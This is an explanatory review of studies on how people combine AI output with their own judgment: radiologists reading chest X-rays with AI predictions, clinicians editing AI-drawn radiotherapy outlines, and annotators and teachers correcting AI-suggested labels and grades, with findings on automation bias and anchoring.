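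A fever recorded in the clinical history, by contrast, is new evidence if it has no connection with the shadow. If fever is also three times as common with pneumonia as without it, 69% is correct.

Double counting can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's estimate is 43% and the AI's prediction is 30%. Because both come from the same image, the AI's lower number is probably a reason to worry a little less about the shadow. But 30% is still higher than the 20% of all patients who have pneumonia, so by itself it is evidence for pneumonia. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises their estimate to 56%, when they should probably have lowered it.

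In the experiment, the specialists judged the two main findings present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% was twice the usual rate. When the prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average gave higher probabilities with it than without it, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

To estimate the weights b and d, the researchers had to know what the AI added to each radiologist's own reading. They used data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI, and trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' answers from the unaided readings and the AI's predictions together. They used this model as the ideal reader. They then compared three descriptions of the radiologists' behavior. The one in which radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fitted the data far better, with a misfit score of 3,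 against 29 and 32 for the others. In that description, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88.

The researchers also sorted the readings by what double counting should do to them:

| Effect of double counting | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
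| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by share, the changes average about +0.2 points, so a tool with large effects on individual cases can appear to have no effect overall. An ideal reader would have improved in all three groups. The double-counting model correctly predicts which groups get better or worse, but the changes it predicts are much smaller than those observed. Part of the observed pattern may come from sorting by the unaided readings, which again favours those with the most room to improve.

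With the estimated weights, a radiologist who counts the shadow twice ends up at 51% instead of 69%, so giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from double counting. If a hospital persuades its radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them to allow for the overlap, it could therefore make uncertain predictions more harmful.

The evidence for double counting is also stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Some people consistently enter figures that are too high or too low on a probability slider. When the researchers corrected for this, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence, so the neglect almost disappeared. The model with double counting still fitted best. Neglect may still be real, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in an experiment where the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities.

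In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests training people to combine probabilities better and training the AI to focus on what people don't already notice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* adds that such an AI could help people more even if it were slightly less accurate by itself. In the pneumonia example, an AI that detected only the second sign would be more useful to the radiologist than one that was very good at spotting the shadow.

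### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until these errors are fixed, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate if they saw its prediction.

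The researchers worked out how best to use the AI's prediction to decide who should read each case for airspace opacity. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a typical radiologist treats a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding.

If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every case. Even if the cost is extremely high, radiologists should read only about half of the cases (51%), mostly without AI. The most accurate division of cases between radiologists and AI would make fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case unaided, and would save $4.90 of the $10.

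If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should instead read about four in five cases with the AI's help, assuming each missed finding costs $10,000. The case for separating people and AI therefore depends on how people currently use AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in an editorial published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

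The calculation covers one finding at a time, which limits its practical use. A hospital that leaves airspace opacity to the AI but wants a person to check for broken ribs still has to pay a radiologist to look at the X-ray. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases may also read them differently.

### How much depends on the five specialists

Some of the results depend on using the specialists' opinion as the standard, and the specialists can be wrong. When the researchers instead scored everyone against the average answer of the other participants, the share of radiologists who were less accurate than the AI fell from 78% to between 43% and 48%. Participants may share habits that the Mount Sinai specialists don't have, which would raise their scores on this measure. Even so, the drop makes the claim that the AI was better than most radiologists less secure.

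The finding that AI had no clear average benefit is more robust. Across six alternative analyses, the effect of the predictions ranged from moving radiologists' assessments 0.6 points closer to the standard to moving them 1.9 points further away.

The value of clinical history is harder to judge. The specialists had read the histories, so radiologists who also read them would be expected to agree with the specialists more often. Reading the history brought other radiologists 1.4 points closer to a standard set by participants who had seen it, but made no significant difference when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. This doesn't mean the history is useless, because people who lack it are a poor standard for judging what it adds. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the measured gain is better diagnosis and how much is agreement between people who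 read the same notes.

A different measure of accuracy shows a slight benefit from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, counting an answer as right if it was on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Accuracy was high even without AI because most of these findings are rare, so a reader can usually be right by ruling them out.

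Martin also found that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched how often they were right gained more. These differences were modest, at 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points respectively for a typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation). Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists improved with AI. That figure alone proves little, because about half would improve by chance if the AI had no effect.

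### Newer AI systems

In a 2026 test by Lemke and colleagues in Munich, none of four commercial AI systems consistently improved radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays. The test is relevant because CheXpert is seven years old, and a better AI might have helped more. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients without AI and with each system, with 14 days between sessions. Some radiologists raised more false alarms with some systems, which made them less accurate at detecting fluid around the lungs and lung nodules. Three of the five read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI.

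The Munich study used the final clinical report, and CT results where available, as its reference standard, so its result doesn't depend on the Mount Sinai panel. However, it included only five radiologists, all with just one to six years' experience.

Another small study, described in EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, did find a benefit. Eight trainee radiologists and medical students read bedside chest X-rays, and all were more accurate when they checked a structured report that AI had filled in. The least experienced improved most and caught up with the others. This fits Martin's finding that weaker readers gain more, but the study included no specialists, so it can't show whether they would benefit.

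The way the AI presents its answer may matter as much as its accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI scans. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 points. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear benefit.

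Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the bare diagnosis, but 63% to 80% with the list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis came mainly from radiologists following correct advice more often. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), but adjusting for this difference didn't remove the advantage.

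This is augmentation, which the chest X-ray experiment did not find. It isn't synergy, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning.

Explanations can also make people trust an AI too much. In an earlier chest X-ray study that RSNA describes, physicians accepted the AI's diagnosis more quickly when the AI pointed to the relevant part of the image, whether or not the diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, they gave the right answer only 23.6% of the time. The AI's mistakes may have fallen on hard cases, which would explain some of the low accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten people read 100 chest scans, and reports that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but wrong explanations.

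### Training and long-term use

The participants in the chest X-ray experiment had little time to learn the tool. They received written instructions, a video and 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and had to answer some questions correctly before they could start. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

Practice doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Each of the Vietnamese radiologists made 120 readings with the AI over the four sessions, and the AI's effect on their accuracy was about the same in the last session as in the first. The researchers offered some of the other radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, but it made no significant difference either.

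More deliberate training may work better. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two field experiments with medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer. AI input during training made the novices more accurate, as did AI input during later practice, and having it at both stages helped most. These results may not carry over to experienced radiologists, who would have to change old habits rather than form new ones.

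*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to follow 389 radiologists as a large American health system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

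The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how often the flags were right and overcorrected less. It could also mean that they checked less carefully and let more of the AI's mistakes through. Agreement rates look the same in both cases, so the hospital would need an independent diagnosis for a sample of the flagged scans, including the ones where the radiologist and the AI agreed.

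## Clinicians editing AI-drawn outlines for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy aims beams of radiation at a tumour, but the beams also damage healthy tissue in their path. Before treatment, clinicians therefore outline two kinds of region on a scan of the patient. The *target* is the tumour plus any nearby tissue where cancer cells may have spread unseen, and it should receive the full dose. The *organs at risk*, such as the spinal cord or the rectum, should receive as little as possible. Planning software then searches for a set of beams that comes close to meeting both aims.

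Errors in the outlines affect the treatment. If the outline of the rectum is too small, the part outside it may receive more radiation than intended. If the outline is too large, the planner may give the tumour a lower dose to protect tissue that isn't rectum.

Clinicians used to draw these outlines by hand, slice by slice, and many now edit an AI's draft instead. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes how the software produces the draft. Older systems take clinicians' organ outlines from 20 or more past patients and stretch them to fit the new scan. Newer systems use a neural network trained on scans in which people have labelled each voxel (a 3D pixel) with the organ it belongs to. The network then predicts the labels for a new scan.

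NICE, the body that assesses health technology for the NHS, approved nine products that draw these outlines in 2023, on condition that a health professional reviews the results. Even though this review is required, comparing unedited outlines with edited ones shows whether the editing achieves anything.

Clinicians have good reasons to check AI-drawn outlines. The AI may draw badly when a metal hip distorts the scan or a tumour has pushed an organ out of place, and the clinician may know about an earlier operation that changed the patient's anatomy. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust. The difficult cases included a patient with transplanted kidneys. In one two-month period, the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of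 11 patients. Staff had corrected such errors wherever they mattered for treatment.

### Scoring an outline

The most common score is the *Dice coefficient*, which measures how much two outlines overlap. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the reference outline contains 100 voxels, the clinician's contains 90, and 80 voxels are in both, Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 0.84. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

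The same positional error lowers the Dice score more for a small organ than for a large one. A square outline 20 mm wide that is 1 mm too far to the left scores 0.95, while one 5 mm wide with the same error scores 0.80. *Surface distance* avoids this problem by measuring the gap between the two edges in millimetres. Researchers report the average gap, the largest gap (the *Hausdorff distance*), or the largest gap after excluding the most extreme 5%.

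An outline can also score well despite a serious error. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026), the AI's lung outline for a patient with a collapsed area of lung scored well but failed visual assessment. Some outlines of the bladder and oesophagus scored poorly but passed, because the assessment considered how easily a clinician could fix them.

### Editing compared with drawing by hand

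*Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing organs by hand with editing AI outlines at a hospital in Bergen, Norway. Eleven dosimetrists, specialists in planning radiation doses, drew 12 organs by hand in each of 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Ten people, including most of the dosimetrists, edited AI outlines of ten of those organs in the same patients.

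| Measure | Drawn by hand | AI, edited | AI, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Dice against the reference | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Spread in Dice (standard deviation) | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| Spread in surface distance | 0.59 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.38 mm |
| Median time per patient | 55 minutes | 17 minutes | none |

Producing and importing the drafts took about another 10 minutes, so the net saving was 28 minutes per patient, or roughly half. On average, the edited outlines scored higher than both the hand-drawn outlines and the unedited AI drafts, which is synergy, but the margin over hand drawing was only 0.01. The hospital clearly gained time and consistency.

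The improvement over the untouched AI is larger, but it was measured against reference outlines from the same department. One experienced dosimetrist drew them, and two colleagues corrected them in turn. Both colleagues had also drawn outlines for the study, and people who worked on the reference did some of the editing. If the department has its own habits, an edit that moves the AI's outline towards them counts as an improvement whether or not it is anatomically better. Even by this standard, editing didn't always help. For the throat muscles used in swallowing, the largest gap from the reference was often smaller in the AI's untouched outlines than in the edited ones.

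The AI produced only one outline of each organ per patient, so its spread of 0.034 reflects only differences between patients, while the other two spread figures also include differences between the people who did the outlining. The edited outlines varied only slightly more than the AI's, which suggests that the editors stayed close to the draft and therefore to each other.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

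Many studies of AI drafts measure how closely clinicians agree, because variation between clinicians is a long-standing problem in radiotherapy. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 such studies. Nearly all found that clinicians agreed more when they edited a shared draft than when they drew by hand.

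The size of the effect depends on the organ. In a study by Walker and colleagues that the review covers, four clinicians outlined the same patients with and without a draft. With the draft, the average Dice score between clinicians rose from 0.78 to 0.93 for the brainstem and from 0.79 to 0.92 for a salivary gland, but stayed about the same for the larynx (0.84 and 0.83). Two other studies found little benefit for lymph nodes in the breast and pelvis. No study found that a draft completely removed the differences between clinicians.

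Some of the extra agreement may come from memory. In several of the studies, clinicians edited drafts for patients whose organs they had outlined by hand one to four weeks earlier.

The larger problem is that a shared draft can bring people together in the wrong place. Suppose one clinician, working by hand, would draw the edge of an organ 3 mm too far out, and another would draw it 3 mm too far in. They differ by 6 mm. Now give both of them a draft that is 8 mm too far out, and let each move it 30% of the way to where they would have drawn it. They finish 6.5 mm and 4.7 mm too far out. The difference between them has shrunk to 1.8 mm, but their average error has grown from 3 mm to 5.6 mm. (Suggested labels can inflate agreement between data annotators in the same way.)

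Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, and they found only one study that explicitly assessed automation bias. In that study, *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025), Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues asked two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, to outline the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, the oncologists edited AI drafts for the same patients. A panel of three specialists then agreed on reference outlines.

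With the drafts, Dice between the two oncologists rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the prostate. Accuracy went the other way:

| Average Dice against the panel, prostate | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, untouched | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI draft, edited | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The oncologists' edits improved the AI's outlines, but the edited outlines were still worse than the ones the oncologists drew by hand. A hospital that compared the edited outlines only with the unedited ones would conclude that the arrangement worked well. The second oncologist's edits also increased the near-largest gap, from 9.7 mm in the AI's draft to 11.8 mm, compared with 5.4 mm in the same oncologist's hand-drawn outlines.

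The harm was limited to structures with unclear edges. Edited outlines of the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which show up clearly on a scan, were about as accurate as hand-drawn ones or slightly better. The AI's first drafts of these were also much better (Dice score 0.91 to 0.93), so the oncologists had less to correct.

Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have seen the draft's flaws and judged it good enough for treatment, rather than trusted the AI too much. The outlines would look the same in either case, and nobody interviewed the oncologists about their reasons. There were only two oncologists, both from one centre, so the result may also reflect these individuals more than editing in general.

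### Starting from a worse draft

If clinicians fully corrected a draft, its quality wouldn't affect the final outline. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues tested this with 13 physicians in Essen, Germany (*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, 2026).

The patients had bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so some clinics take a new scan at every treatment session and redraw the target while the patient lies on the table. Software carries the target over from an earlier scan, and a physician corrects the result. The Essen team used three methods to carry the target over. Two were algorithms that stretched the outline to fit the new scan, using AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum as a guide. The third copied the old outline unchanged.

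The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where the two stretching algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. They chose 13 short segments of outline, all close to landmarks such as the pubic bone. They lined up the two scans at the landmark and copied the approved outline from the first scan to the second, which gave them a reference that didn't depend on a panel redrawing the second scan. The physicians corrected the cases in three sittings, starting from a different draft each time and without knowing which method had produced it.

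Thirteen physicians corrected two drafts of each of 13 segments, one from the better algorithm and one from the worse, which gave 169 pairs of corrected outlines. The worse draft led to the worse final outline in 151 pairs (89%). If the starting draft had made no difference, this would have happened about half the time.

The physicians made larger changes to the worse drafts in 119 of the 169 pairs, but the changes weren't large enough. On average, 70% of a draft's error remained after correction, so an edge that began 10 mm out of place finished 7 mm out. The most effective physicians left 43% of the error, and the least effective left all of it. Those with more than two years' experience of outlining left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than less experienced physicians.

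In the earlier formula for numerical outputs, the share of error removed (b) would be about 0.3 here, and the unexplained scatter in the results suggests reviewer noise (s) of about 2 mm. With those values, editing improves accuracy only where the AI's outline is typically off by more than 2.8 mm. This threshold is rough because physicians may well leave an edge alone when it looks right, adding no noise there.

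A consensus outline combining the 13 physicians' outlines still contained 62% of the draft's error, which was not significantly better than the average for individual physicians. Averaging reduces random differences between reviewers, but it can't remove much anchoring when everyone starts from the same draft and under-corrects it in the same direction. This is a reason to be wary of reference standards that experts create by editing an AI's outlines.

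The remaining errors could affect treatment. Planners add a safety margin around the target, and redrawing the target at each session is meant to allow a smaller margin that spares more healthy tissue. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the target areas missed by the usually worse algorithm would have received an effective dose below 95% before correction, and 23% still would have after it. Widening the margin to 7 mm cut this to 8%, but a wider margin gives up some of the benefit of redrawing. The missed areas were few and small, typically 1.4% of the target, and errors that fall in different places at each session would partly even out over a course of treatment.

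Guberina and colleagues picked places where the algorithms disagreed, so an ordinary draft would contain fewer large errors. They also didn't ask anyone to draw the target from scratch, so we can't tell whether the physicians would have done better without a draft, as Arjmandi's oncologists did. Some physicians may have kept their outlines close to the draft because the target's edge was hard to see and they had at most 100 minutes for ten cases. That would still be anchoring, but telling them to be bolder would do little to fix it.

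### Showing clinicians where the AI is unsure

One possible remedy is to show reviewers which parts of a draft are doubtful. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, in which four experienced oncologists in Sweden edited AI outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients.

The researchers trained ten versions of the AI on overlapping parts of the same set of 434 cases. Uncertainty was low where the versions gave similar predictions for a voxel and high where they differed. A coloured map laid over the scan showed this uncertainty. The oncologists first edited the outlines without the map, then again with it at least four weeks later.

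Three of the four oncologists worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell by 0.7 minutes from 4.5, by 1 minute from 7 and by 2 minutes from 6. The fourth only estimated the time, giving 7 minutes for both rounds. The map mainly affected editing in areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists changed half as many voxels of the prostate outline as before. Changes to the rectum outline showed no clear trend. The researchers had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain areas.

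Fewer edits are an improvement only if the skipped edits were unnecessary. Rogowski and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no independent reference outlines for the edited cases. The drafts were already close to what the oncologists wanted (Dice between draft and edited outline was 0.97 to 0.99), so many of the skipped edits were plausibly trivial. But ten versions of an AI trained on one hospital's outlines can all make the same mistake, and the map would then mark it as safe. One oncologist worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

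The map always came second, so some of the time saved may reflect practice. Opinions about the map were also a poor guide to its influence. The oncologist who didn't find it helpful changed their ratings the most and became less confident about both organs.

### Edits that make no difference to the dose

An edit can bring an outline closer to the reference and still leave the treatment unchanged. If an organ lies far from the target, the dose around it is low, and moving its edge by 3 mm barely affects the dose it receives. Next to the target, the dose can fall steeply over a few millimetres, so the same edit may change the organ's dose considerably. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises clinicians to edit an outline only if this will affect the treatment plan.

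In the Norwegian study, editing raised Dice by 0.05 but made little difference to the estimated doses. A full course of treatment was typically 66 to 68 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. For the brainstem, the average error in the maximum dose was 3.0 Gy with unedited outlines, 2.7 Gy with edited ones and 2.5 Gy with hand-drawn ones. For one salivary gland, the average error was slightly larger after editing. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in these averages, so errors for individual patients were often larger.

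Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, used automatic planning software to make two new treatment plans for each of 20 patients, one with edited outlines of the organs at risk and one with unedited outlines. They found no significant difference in dose to the target or to any organ.

This doesn't prove that the plans were equivalent. With edited outlines, 46% of the penile bulb, a small structure below the prostate, received at least 50 Gy, compared with 56% with untouched ones. Even that gap wasn't statistically significant, because the results varied so much between patients. The researchers also chose cases that the software could plan in one attempt, and they didn't test untouched outlines of the target, where errors matter most.

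Dose limits are another reason for caution. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (2026) compares unedited AI outlines with hand-drawn ones for 29 organs. For 88.1% of the structures, dose and volume differed by no more than 5%. But of the cases in which an organ exceeded its dose limit, 24.6% appeared only with the AI's outline and 1.7% only with the hand-drawn one. If the hand-drawn outlines were right, a planner relying on the AI would sometimes have changed a plan to fix a problem that didn't exist. Small differences can therefore matter when an organ's dose is close to its limit, so it is sensible to spend editing time on the outlines of those organs.

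Dose measurements can also make a poor outline look good. Arjmandi and colleagues calculated how well plans designed for the panel's outlines covered the oncologists' versions of the target. The edited outlines were less accurate than the hand-drawn ones but were often covered better, because they made the middle of the prostate too small and a small outline is easier to cover. When the researchers made a new plan for each set of outlines, all the plans met the clinic's standards, but a plan can cover an inaccurate outline perfectly and still miss part of the prostate.

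### Heavy editors and light editors

Clinicians who edit the same AI's outlines can develop different habits. Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, studied five radiation therapists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, using outlines from 195 patients with head and neck cancer. For each therapist and each of four structures, the researchers picked the cases with the least, the median and the most editing. All five therapists then judged these outlines without knowing who had edited them.

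The therapist who edited outlines of one salivary gland much less than the other therapists did received the lowest rating for that gland, with an average of 2.2 out of 3 outlines judged acceptable. Another therapist edited outlines of the mouth cavity more heavily than colleagues did and also averaged 2.2. The best-rated therapist scored between 2.8 and 3.0 on every structure. The two low ratings may reflect undercorrection and overcorrection, respectively, but each score reflects colleagues' opinions of only three outlines. The therapists also edited outlines for different patients, so a heavy editor may have had harder cases.

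Editing habits also change over time. Mason and colleagues tracked about 40 staff over 18 months. Excluding three structures for which the software or local practice had changed, the share of AI outlines that staff left unedited rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, mostly after the first two months. Staff said they had become more standardised and had stopped making edits that wouldn't affect the plan. Mason and colleagues think automation bias probably contributed too. As with the radiologists who rejected fewer blood-clot flags each year, records of what people changed can't show whether they were sensibly holding back or paying less attention.

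Feedback can change how much a person edits. For *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues monitored four therapists in Cyprus across more than 400 patients. For 13 of 14 structures, the therapists edited less in routine work than staff had when the hospital first tested the software. In the ten days after the researchers showed them these results, one therapist's average similarity score between draft and final outline fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means much heavier editing. The researchers read this as a reduction in automation bias, but nobody checked whether the new outlines were more accurate, so it could equally be overcorrection by someone who had just learned that managers were counting edits.

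To learn whether its clinicians draw more accurate outlines with the AI or without it, a hospital needs some cases with independent reference outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists mentions putting deliberate errors into drafts to test for bias, and it suggests that clinicians keep drawing a subset of cases by hand to maintain their skills. The hospital could also use those hand-drawn cases for this comparison if another clinician edited the AI's draft for the same patients and a panel that hadn't seen the draft drew the reference outlines.

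## Annotators correcting AI-suggested labels, with and without a right answer

People who train AI systems need many labeled examples, such as online comments marked "offensive" or "not offensive". Annotators, the people who add these labels, used to start from scratch. Now an AI often proposes each label, and the annotator confirms or changes it. Researchers call this *pre-annotation*. Social scientists also use it to sort interviews and conversations by theme.

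*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers classified messages from chemistry tutoring sessions. Two people with chemistry expertise labelled 166 messages by hand, and the researchers then adjusted the instructions for an AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro, until its labels closely matched human ones. Two annotators reviewed every label the AI assigned and either confirmed or replaced it. The resulting labels became the study's *gold standard*, or reference standard.

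A wrong label can affect every model that later learns from it, whereas a wrong sales forecast affects one product for a short time. Random labeling mistakes do limited harm, because a model trained on thousands of examples tends to average them out. Consistent mistakes are worse, and pre-annotation, in which annotators start from suggested labels, seems to produce more of them. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they started from suggested labels. Suppose an AI often reads the wrong column of a table, and annotators miss half of these errors. A model trained on their labels can learn to read the wrong column too. If the same labels are used to test that model, errors that match the wrong labels will count as correct.

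### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and decided whether the figure was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 everything else in its supply chain.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors, and they knew the right figures from earlier work by experts.

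Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored participants on the other seven, where three suggestions were right and four were wrong. They also randomly varied the correction task and the pay, giving eight groups. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to reject it. Separately, half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

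Accuracy here meant judging the suggestion correctly. Someone who rejected a wrong figure got credit even if they replaced it with another wrong figure or weren't asked for a replacement. The experiment therefore measured how well people notice errors, but not whether they could fix them.

People who had to type the right value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than people who only had to reject the wrong ones. The effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out, with 68% for those who typed corrections and 66% for the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

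Beck and colleagues treat the extra undercorrection as a problem, but most of the scored suggestions in this test were wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy. Requiring a little extra effort per correction may therefore help when the AI is good, unless missed errors are very harmful. For organisations that want to catch more errors, the researchers suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the correct values, so that nobody saves effort by accepting a suggestion.

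How often people noticed an error depended heavily on its type. They rejected 82% of figures with a mistake such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. When they had to apply the accounting rules to see the error, they rejected only 31%. A similar lack of knowledge led to overcorrection. Only 21% of people correctly judged the suggestion for a BlackBerry table, which was right, because recognising this required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Beck and colleagues point out that such a process could favour companies that report their emissions in unclear or misleading ways.

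If the four wrong suggestions included one of each type (a digit error, a wrong year, a wrong scope and a broken rule), these figures imply that participants rejected about two thirds of the wrong suggestions and, given their overall accuracy, about a third of the right ones. Even if they had replaced every rejected error with the right figure, they would have improved only an AI that was less than about 67% accurate. But a single hard item, the BlackBerry table, probably accounts for most of the right suggestions they rejected. Without it, the threshold would be around 87%.

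Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a clear difference. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, though a much larger one didn't help the radiologists reading chest X-rays either. The three wrong suggestions in a row gave participants a reason to lose trust only if they noticed the errors, because nobody seems to have pointed them out.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show augmentation, or whether wrong suggestions misled people who would otherwise have found the right figure. The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* did test people without AI help. On examples the AI got wrong, people were less accurate when they saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning than when they had no help. This comparison covered only examples on which the AI was fairly unsure, where a person's own judgment should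 have been most useful.

### Reviewers who like AI, and reviewers who don't

About 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task, in a survey that seemed unrelated. Their answers predicted their accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with more negative views of AI rejected more suggestions, so they caught more errors but also changed more correct answers. They were still more accurate overall. People who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions, as did participants who hadn't taken the survey.

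The test favoured sceptics because so many of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Enthusiasts could well do better with an AI that is nearly always right, so the result doesn't show that an organisation should hire sceptics as reviewers.

People with different attitudes may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. A cleaner test is to show everyone the same suggestion and change only who they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

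Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list marking each of the five answers as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given this grade, and told the rest that an AI had. They also varied whether the student got four answers right, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggestion too harsh, or only one, which made the fair grade 2 and the suggestion too generous. The teachers then gave their own grade.

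| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Every suggested grade was 3 points off. The teachers could work out the fair grade by counting, but on average they corrected only about half of the error when the suggestion was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous.

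When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI. The unadjusted difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.3 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. When the grade was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference, but that estimate is much less precise, with a plausible range from 0.63 points less error with the AI label to 0.41 points more. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and generous grades.

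Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers defer to a strict AI in particular because strictness makes it seem competent. They estimate that beliefs about the AI's ability account for about 73% of the effect. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so some may have chosen a rating that justified that grade. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because they thought the AI was more able.

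The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. Similarly, in the emissions experiment, people who liked AI and people under 35 missed more errors. But the Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all, and they still left more of its harsh mistakes in place.

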